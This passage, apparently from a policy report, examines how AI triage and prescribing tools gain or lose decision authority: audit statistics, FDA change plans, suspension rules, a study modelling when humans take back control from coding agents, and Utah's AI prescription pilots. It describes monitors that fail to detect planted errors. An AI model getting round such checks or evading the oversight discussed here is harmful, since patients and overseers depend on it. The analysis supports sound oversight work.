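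Audits can break the loop. A 5% audit of the 900 callers who went home covers 45 people, and on average one of them will have been in danger. Since each audited caller represents 20, the estimate becomes 10 + 20 = 30 of 1,000, the correct figure. But there is about a 37% chance that the audit finds nobody in danger, so developers would have to combine many months of audits before relying on the estimate.

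The service must also decide whether the tool keeps its authority after an update. Its record comes from the old version, and a new version that performs better on average may still miss callers whom the old one caught. Returning the tool to the first stage after every update would discourage suppliers from fixing known faults. As a compromise, the service can run both versions for a while and send a caller home only if both rate her safe. The pair cannot miss anyone whom the old version would have caught, so the old record still supports the decision, though the pair will raise more false alarms. Meanwhile, nurses follow up the callers whom only the new version rated safe, because the service has no evidence about these cases.

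Running the old version alongside the new one works only if the old version is still available and the callers have not changed. If another company has already replaced the underlying model, the old version is gone, and it is safer to return the action to A1 until the tool has passed its tests again.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, significant changes to a medical device normally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews a list of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission. FDA issued its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version (2025) dates from August 2025 and is final, though like other FDA guidance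 it is not binding.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise what a plan must contain:

- A description of modifications lists specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and states whether software or people will install them and whether every site will get the same version.
- A modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, along with procedures for monitoring the device and for returning to the previous version.
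- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. A change that the plan doesn't cover, or that fails the plan's criteria, will usually need a new submission, and selling a device that departs from its plan can break the law.

One of FDA's worked examples is close to triage. Software in intensive care sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that passes can go into use without a new submission. In a variation, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no tests for it.

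The 2024 text asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original stops small losses from building up over successive updates. The text also asks manufacturers to commit to abandoning any change that fails its tests if they cannot resolve the failure. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, even continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

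These plans mainly cover changes to a model, not changes to its authority. A change must stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk report that in one of FDA's examples, making a skin-lesion tool available directly to patients falls outside the plan, so a supplier probably could not use a plan to move a tool from advising nurses to sending callers home. A supplier's plan also does not cover changes that a hospital makes to its own workflow, such as letting ratings take effect when no nurse responds. Going back to the previous version does not help if a new patient population is causing the errors.

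Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

In August 2026, FDA also published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy and was open for comment until October. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has allowed for this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests,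 having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's underlying model.

That reluctance seems right for send-home decisions. The exchange depends on monitoring to reveal a fault before it does much damage, and in the example above even the fastest method allowed about 25 extra misses. The exchange is easier to justify for actions such as booking routine visits, where finding a fault late does little harm.

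### Rules for stepping down

Monitoring protects people only if alarms lead to action. Liu and Liu's scheme provides for downgrading or suspending an action, and Boston and colleagues match the response to the severity of the failure. If a failure compromises the whole process, automation stops. If it produces seriously wrong results, a person reviews them before anyone relies on them. Lesser failures are sampled periodically or handled automatically.

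In a test on 220 runs of an early-stage system that audited synthetic documents, routing rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, which saved a lot of work. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A short list of alarms may therefore mean only that the monitor fails to detect the errors that matter.

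For the telephone line, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The cumulative chart raises an alarm | Return the action to A1 and investigate |
| The tool sends home a caller whom its limits exclude | Suspend the action at once |
| Audits or callbacks fall behind schedule | Let the tool decide fewer cases until staff catch up |
| The software or its input data change without testing | Return the action to A1 until the tests are complete |

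An overdue audit should be one of the triggers for withdrawing the AI's authority, because a service that stops checking for missed cases will find none, and its record will look misleadingly good. The service should write the rules for withdrawal before it needs them, because after a death, managers who have come to depend on the tool will find reasons to treat the case as exceptional.

Any nurse on duty, or the shift manager at the plant, should be able to suspend the tool without first proving it is at fault. The supplier needs the same power because it can see more than any single customer. If 20 services of the size in the example pooled their audits, they would expect ten misses a month before a shared fault and 30 after it, and would notice the change within weeks. FDA's discussion paper leaves open how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide monitoring, so for now they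 have to settle it by contract.

When a service suspends the tool, nurses must take over its decisions. At four minutes a call, 10,000 decisions a month take 667 nurse hours, or roughly four full-time posts. If the service has cut those posts, suspending the tool creates a queue, and some callers will come to harm while they wait. Managers will know this and hesitate to suspend it. A service that could find 200 spare nurse hours a month at short notice could take back 3,000 decisions. That is a sensible limit on how many to delegate, unless the service has a cautious default for the rest. Nurses who are out of practice may need more than four minutes a call and may miss more.

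The plant has an easier task because its managers can hold every lot until its culture results come back, as long as the cold store has room.

A service can often reduce the tool's authority for only some callers. If the misses all involve back pain, the service can return callers with back pain to nurses and leave the tool in charge of the rest. Before doing so, the service should check that the audit covers the other callers well enough to show that they are unaffected.

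Returning authority to a tool takes more evidence than removing it. Suppose a tool loses its authority after three audited misses, and the next month's audit of 500 decisions finds none. A clean month like this would occur 61% of the time if the tool misses 1 per 1,000 decisions and 22% of the time if it still misses 3 per 1,000, so it is weak evidence of recovery. The service needs about 1,500 audited decisions without a miss, plus about 550 more for each miss, to conclude with the sequential test that the rate is back to 1 per 1,000, using the same 20-to-1 ratio as for promotion. A tool that had fully recovered would need about 3,000 audited decisions on average, or six months of audits.

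Restoring a tool's authority should require more evidence than suspending it, because restoring a faulty tool can lead to deaths, while suspending a sound one only takes up nurses' time, provided there are enough nurses. Good performance figures alone should not be enough to restore it. The service should also know what caused the misses and test the repair on new cases. Food inspectors have long used similar formal rules for switching between normal and stricter checks, with separate conditions for each direction.

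### A model of when people should take back control

Fixed triggers treat each alarm separately, but errors may cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this for AI agents working on a long task. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result then makes its next diagnosis worse. The paper distinguishes state incidents, in which the agent is wrong about the state of its project, from action incidents, in which it attempts something invalid.

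The model uses a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In simplified form, the rate of incidents of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

where μᵢ is the baseline rate and the sum runs over all past incidents, each of some type j at some time s. The function φᵢⱼ gives the extra risk that such an incident adds, which fades as time passes. For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5 a month and each incident adds 1 a month, halving every two weeks. The rate is 1.5 just after an isolated incident, 1.0 two weeks later and 0.75 after four weeks. Two incidents on the same day would raise it to 2.5.

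Yan and colleagues tested whether incident history helps predict errors. They fitted the model to recorded sessions of coding agents from five software projects, then tested it on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. It predicted the timing of incidents better than a model with the same background information but no incident history, by 10.0 nats, a unit of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). Spread evenly over the 52 incidents, this gain is about 21% more probability for each. The gain for timing and type together was 15.3 nats. History also improved prediction in a second dataset, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions.

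These results are exploratory. Yan and colleagues describe the labels as provisional, and they tried other versions of the analysis before settling on the larger test set. Better prediction also does not show that one error caused the next, because a hard task can produce several errors independently.

The second half of the paper uses the idea to decide who should be in control. A supervisor can leave the AI to work alone or take over with the AI's help, and while in charge can choose how much effort to spend on checking. The paper assumes that more checking weakens the effect of past incidents on future ones. Running costs, incidents and handovers count against the supervisor. A learning algorithm then finds a policy by trial and error, using a record of recent incidents in which older ones count for less. The policy sets how likely a switch is over the next short interval, rather than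 ordering one immediately.

All the control results come from a simulation that the researchers designed, and none from medicine or food. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Score when the AI starts in control | Score when a person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without it | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
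| Person always in control | | −96.0 |
| Approximate best possible, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control based on recent incidents worked better than either fixed arrangement. Without a memory of when incidents had happened, the learned switching policy did worse than leaving a person in control throughout.

The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, people were in charge 46% of the time in the main simulation. Their share fell to 0.9% when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and rose to 74% when the effect was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its main value cut their share from 76% to 14%, and incidents increased. On a triage line, such a policy would allow more missed emergencies when nurses were short, unless the service also set a hard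 cap on missed emergencies. Higher handover costs made the policy leave control where it was for longer. This resembles the gap between the thresholds for withdrawing and restoring the AI's authority, but it favours the AI as readily as the person.

The model is hard to transfer to triage because it assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. A service that audits 5% of its "safe" decisions finds one miss in 20, and finds it later. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents build up before anyone takes over, and may make sustained supervision more valuable.

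In the model, risk also fades with time, so handing control back to the tool becomes attractive after a quiet period. That suits a coding agent whose earlier mistake is no longer in the material it works from. But missing one caller's heart attack does not make a triage tool more likely to miss the next caller's. If misses cluster on a triage line, they more likely share a cause, such as a faulty update, and the danger remains until someone finds and removes it. The same applies to a contaminated slicer at the plant. A quiet month under human control would not show that the tool is safe again, because the tool was not making the decisions.

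Yan and colleagues leave critical incidents to an immediate override outside their model, so a service that adopted a switching policy like theirs would still need a nurse authorized to suspend the tool at once.

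## How regulators grant authority in steps

Utah was the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Its contract with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a video service staffed by human doctors, raises the system's authority in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws for doctors and pharmacists.

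Renewing a prescription is a form of triage, because the system has to separate requests that are safe to approve from those that need a doctor. A miss means renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. A false alarm can also do harm, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for an appointment may have a stroke.

### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Patients prove their identity and upload a photo of their pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health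 changes.

It then approves, refuses or escalates the request. If it approves, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. It refuses if it cannot confirm who she is or what she takes. It escalates to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if her answers conflict, or if her case falls outside the guidelines. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the system began renewing prescriptions in December 2025, and patients pay $4 for each renewal. It may renew about 190 drugs, including cholesterol tablets, antidepressants and blood thinners. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

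The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. On Liu and Liu's gradient, the first phase is A2 and the other two are A3. The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, so a physician may review a dangerous renewal only after the patient has taken the drug for weeks.

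Accounts differ on whether the count of 250 applies to the whole pilot or to each drug class. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 for each class, but the signed agreement counted patients across the whole system. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately, with the Office's approval, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled. The Office does not describe a similar change for the next 1,000.

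The change is a clear improvement. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might nearly all have wanted blood pressure or cholesterol tablets, and that record could have allowed the system to renew antidepressants without prior review. Counting by group reduces the problem but does not remove it. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the much riskier blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the groups follow those classes, a run of aspirin renewals could earn the system authority over all three. Even 250 renewals of a single drug without a serious error would only rule out a serious-error rate above about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

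### Measures without pass marks

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no numeric thresholds. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often a renewal reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. However, the Office's general account of its clinical pilots refers to a numeric agreement rate that a tool must meet.

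Using the approval rate as a benchmark creates a bad incentive. The Office wants companies to gain nothing by escalating less, but a company that has to report its approval rate as a sign of performance may well prefer a high one.

Agreement with physicians is a weak test here too, particularly because the contract does not require reviewers to consult the patient's full medical record. If the patient's kidneys are failing but this is missing from both the system's input and the information the reviewer reads, the reviewer can agree with the system on a dangerous renewal.

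The agreement also lacks a rule for returning the system to an earlier stage. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. The Office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing, which would presumably let him return the system to full review, but the agreement doesn't require him to do so, whatever the results. A fault that deserves a month of closer checking could therefore lead to a long exchange of letters or the end of the pilot.

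### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office on April 20 and recommended suspending the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

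The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They invited board members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

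The state had the better argument on whether to suspend the pilot. Physicians were still checking every renewal before issue, so suspension would have prevented little harm but would have stopped the learning. The state's reply hardly addressed the later phases, though, where the board's concern is strongest. The directors promised to move past phase one only after "consistent safety", which they did not define, and reserved the right to cancel if the system missed safety benchmarks that the agreement had never quantified.

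Bressman (2026), an outside critic, described Utah's approach as a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. The same story reported that none of the five specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

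### Health records and riskier drugs

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a partial answer in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum, dated May 6, considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug.

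The Office considered a strict rule, a softer rule, and no change. The strict rule would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The softer rule would make Doctronic recommend one of these on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. The Office chose the softer rule, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access under the strict one.

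The memorandum's other reasons varied in quality. It noted that conventional renewals often get little scrutiny from a covering clinician working through a queue, and that Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to the board's claim that every refill involves a careful reassessment. But the memorandum also conceded that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while Doctronic relies on a typed conversation, and that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

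The weakest argument was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most. The same memorandum went on to propose blood tests and physician visits for several drugs that remained on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the system would ask before each refill about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would go to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90 and review her twice a year after that, and current laboratory values would have to be on file.
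- The system could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The Office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger a fatal rhythm. A regulator should respond this way when an error is irreversible and leaves almost no time to correct it, because a later review cannot help a patient whose heart has stopped. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Its published summary of contract changes mentions those removals and the new way of counting, but not the screening questions or blood tests.

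### The pilot's results so far

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

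The fullest figures come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on October 22, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data: patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is checking the results with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

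If the reviewers looked at no more than the renewals the AI completed, 13 is over 2% of them. This suggests that some of the 3% disagreement involved more than paperwork. It does not mean that 2% of patients came to harm, since physicians could stop the renewals in phase one.

The low completion figure seems inconsistent with earlier state data. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The two sources probably count different things, since a request can end before the AI makes a recommendation, such as when the patient fails the identity check. The low completion rate weakens the case that the pilot saves doctors much work, but it is not a safety problem in itself, because a cautious system should escalate often.

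It also slows the move to higher authority. In July the pilot was still in phase one, and the company expected to leave it soon. The pilot had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached 250 renewals by the AI itself. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each is a group, getting them all through phase one requires at least 2,250 renewals, which would take almost three years at the pace of the first nine months. Phase three would also produce few cases at that pace, because 5% to 10% of about 65 renewals a month is only three to seven.

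The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The Office treats any continuation as a new decision, and the law allows it to grant up to two 12-month extensions. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

### Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements are more specific. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot with Legion Health that covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as common antidepressants. The AI must hand the case over at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

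Doctronic's 97% agreement rate would fail the first of these tests. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. The test also counts all disagreements equally, so a system could pass with four dangerous approvals but fail with five unnecessary escalations.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, gives an AI more authority by letting it diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions. The Office limits it to prescribing creams and gels that are safe for most people. The AI must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, exclusions the Office calls hard stops.

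Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Office's own account describes requirements that are stricter in some respects. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final stage includes a monthly audit of at least 10%.

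| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
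| Pass mark | None in the agreement | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Automatic return to full review | No | None in the state's summary | Yes |

The most important difference is in the last row. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. Any of these immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physicians, so nobody has to decide, under pressure from the company, whether the event was serious enough to justify a pause.

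Nolla's second pass mark is also better than an agreement rate alone because it focuses on the errors that matter most. It could still be easy to pass if few patients with a hard stop apply. Among 500 patients, there might be only 25 with a hard stop, and a system that caught all 25 could still miss up to 11% of such patients in future. Adding planted cases would make the test much stronger.

Only Nolla's acne pilot has a rule that automatically returns it to an earlier stage of autonomy. This is strange, because a wrong acne cream usually causes a rash that clears up, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The Office's stated policy is to demand more evidence when harm is greater and harder to undo. Adding Nolla's rule to the Doctronic agreement would bring that agreement closer to the policy.

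### FDA and devices that act alone

A state can waive only its own rules. In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the company needs that permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

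Some software that advises clinicians is not a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

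A tool that suggests an urgency level to a nurse and shows its reasons might qualify for the exemption, but one that talks directly to callers would not, because they are not health professionals. FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, partly because a clinician may not have time to check the software's reasoning. The agency relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026, but the conditions in the Act still apply.

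The fourth condition concerns only what a professional is able to do, so a tool can be exempt even if she rarely overrules it. Such a tool can decide most cases in practice without any regulator having checked its miss rate.

FDA has no general system for granting autonomy in steps to software that counts as a device. A manufacturer states an intended use, and FDA decides whether the evidence supports it. Giving the software more authority usually means a new intended use and therefore a new submission.

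FDA's 2018 authorisation of ContaCT shows how much the intended use matters. The software looks for signs of a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. It can speed up care but cannot rule anyone out. Clinicians still read every scan in the usual way, so a patient whom the software misses gets no early alert but still has the scan read.

The other device, IDx-DR, does rule people out. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye doctor, and the rest return for another test in 12 months. In the trial behind the decision, it missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease. That miss rate would be indefensible for telling callers with chest pain to stay home, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually progresses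 slowly enough for the next test to catch it, and because many patients would otherwise not have been tested.

### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, covers triage explicitly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that classifies emergency calls, prioritizes ambulance dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The list would almost certainly cover the telephone line for the woman with the odd feeling in her chest, but it is less clear whether it would cover a tool that only books routine GP visits. It does not include the release of corned beef, which food law governs instead.

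The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. A triage tool does this with every caller, so its supplier probably could not use the exemption.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias. In the trial with AI-trained physicians, training did not prevent this bias.

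The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve each case, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of biometric identification. An A3 triage tool could therefore comply. But a service that takes seriously the power to reverse an output would have to show that its overseers find wrong ratings within the correction window.

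These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, triage tools in the EU are mainly subject to existing rules on medical devices and data protection.

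Data-protection law already restricts significant decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a triage score that nurses almost never overrule. If so, calling the tool advisory would not be enough to avoid the restriction.

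### Liability when no clinician saw the case

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to blame, and the doctor is licensed, insured and answerable to a disciplinary board. If an automated system makes the same mistake, the blame could fall on the developer, a physician who may never have seen the request, the pharmacy or the state. A commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, adds the patient who accepted the terms of service to that list.

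In Utah's pilot, a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement also requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the Office and the Division that arise from the pilot.

The named physician faces less risk of discipline than this suggests. In its public answers, the Office describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the Division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. It would be harsh to punish physicians for decisions they never saw, but exempting them means that naming them provides little accountability.

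Civil claims face other obstacles. The May memorandum found that Doctronic's terms of service denied malpractice liability and the existence of a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed removing both denials for AI renewals and lifting the cap, and it now tells the public that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The JAMA Internal Medicine commentary, published at the end of August, still reported terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford also called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

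Nolla's agreement may leave patients with fewer legal remedies than Doctronic's. The Doctronic agreement states that it does not waive any legal remedy of a person harmed by the AI. Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", except as related to the relief it grants and only under laws it does not waive. The Office still assures patients that they keep all their usual remedies. Only a court could settle whether the narrower wording reduces them.

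Outside Utah, the most likely defendant is the organisation that let the tool act. A patient could argue that the organisation was negligent in delegating the decision, choosing that tool, or monitoring it so loosely. She could also sue the supplier over a defective product, although US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A malpractice claim against an individual clinician is harder if no clinician handled her case.

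When a tool's errors are statistical, the families of people it harms may have no one to hold liable. Suppose a telephone service tests its tool properly, finds a miss rate of 1%, publishes the figure and follows up its callers. The tool then tells a woman who is having a heart attack to stay at home, and she dies. The service may have acted reasonably, and the tool worked as well as its supplier had promised. A court would consider whether a nurse had handled that call competently, but it may find no equivalent fault here, and the woman's family could receive nothing. A service that benefits from delegating these decisions should compensate families for such deaths whether or not anyone was at fault, and a contract can require this without a change in the law.

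The European Union's revised product liability directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects that arise from updates under their control. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Liability still requires a defect, however, so a person harmed by a miss within the tool's stated error rate may not be compensated.

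Any of these claims also requires evidence of what happened. Doctronic must log each decision its system makes, but the agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient would therefore need the company's logs to show which questions the AI asked and what they answered.

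## Evidence from clinical triage

Clinical services have tried triage tools at most of the levels from A1 to A3. They have checked for missed cases in very different ways, and the tools with the most authority do not always have the best evidence.

### Advice to emergency nurses

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues at Yale and Johns Hopkins conducted one of the largest tests of an advisory tool, in three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. They compared the six months before each department introduced the tool with the six months after, covering about 175,000 visits.

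In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe how the tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to predict three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent on the five-level American scale. Otherwise, it chooses among levels 3 to 5 by the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and then assigns whatever level she thinks is right, so the tool is at A1.

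After the tool was introduced, the share of visits given the lower-urgency ratings of 4 or 5 rose from 24% to 35%. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted news article that quotes the study at length, reports that nurses also became better at identifying patients who went on to need critical care. Such a large shift towards lower urgency could easily have led them to miss more of these patients. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

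Taylor's team found misses by linking each rating to the patient's later care in hospital. This method covers every visit at little cost, but the study did not follow patients after they left, so it would not have counted a death at home as a miss. Chest pain also became more common among patients rated low urgency. That may be safe in a department that gives every patient with chest pain a rapid ECG, but the same change would be alarming in telephone triage.

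Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, while nurses who often disagreed always did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may simply have been better nurses who knew when the tool was right. If so, the result does not mean that nurses should overrule the tool less.

More skilled nurses can agree with a triage tool more often than less skilled ones even if it influences nobody. Suppose a tool picks the correct level 70% of the time and two nurses never look at it. If their errors are independent of the tool's, a nurse who is right 80% of the time and the tool will both be correct on 56% of visits. For a nurse who is right 50% of the time, the figure is 35%. To separate skill from influence, a department could hide the recommendation on a random share of visits and compare each nurse's decisions with and without it.

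The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues estimate that this added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin over six months if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Levin works for Danaher, the tool's maker. The study also compared periods before and after the tool's introduction during the pandemic years, so it cannot fully separate the tool's effect from changes in demand. Still, a hospital that believes the higher figure has a strong financial reason to buy the tool, regardless of its effect on the miss rate.

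Nurses without such a tool often misjudge how urgently patients need care. Basu points out that in the audit of 5.3 million Californian visits, nurses using the standard scale gave its top ratings to only about two-thirds of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention. They also under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients.

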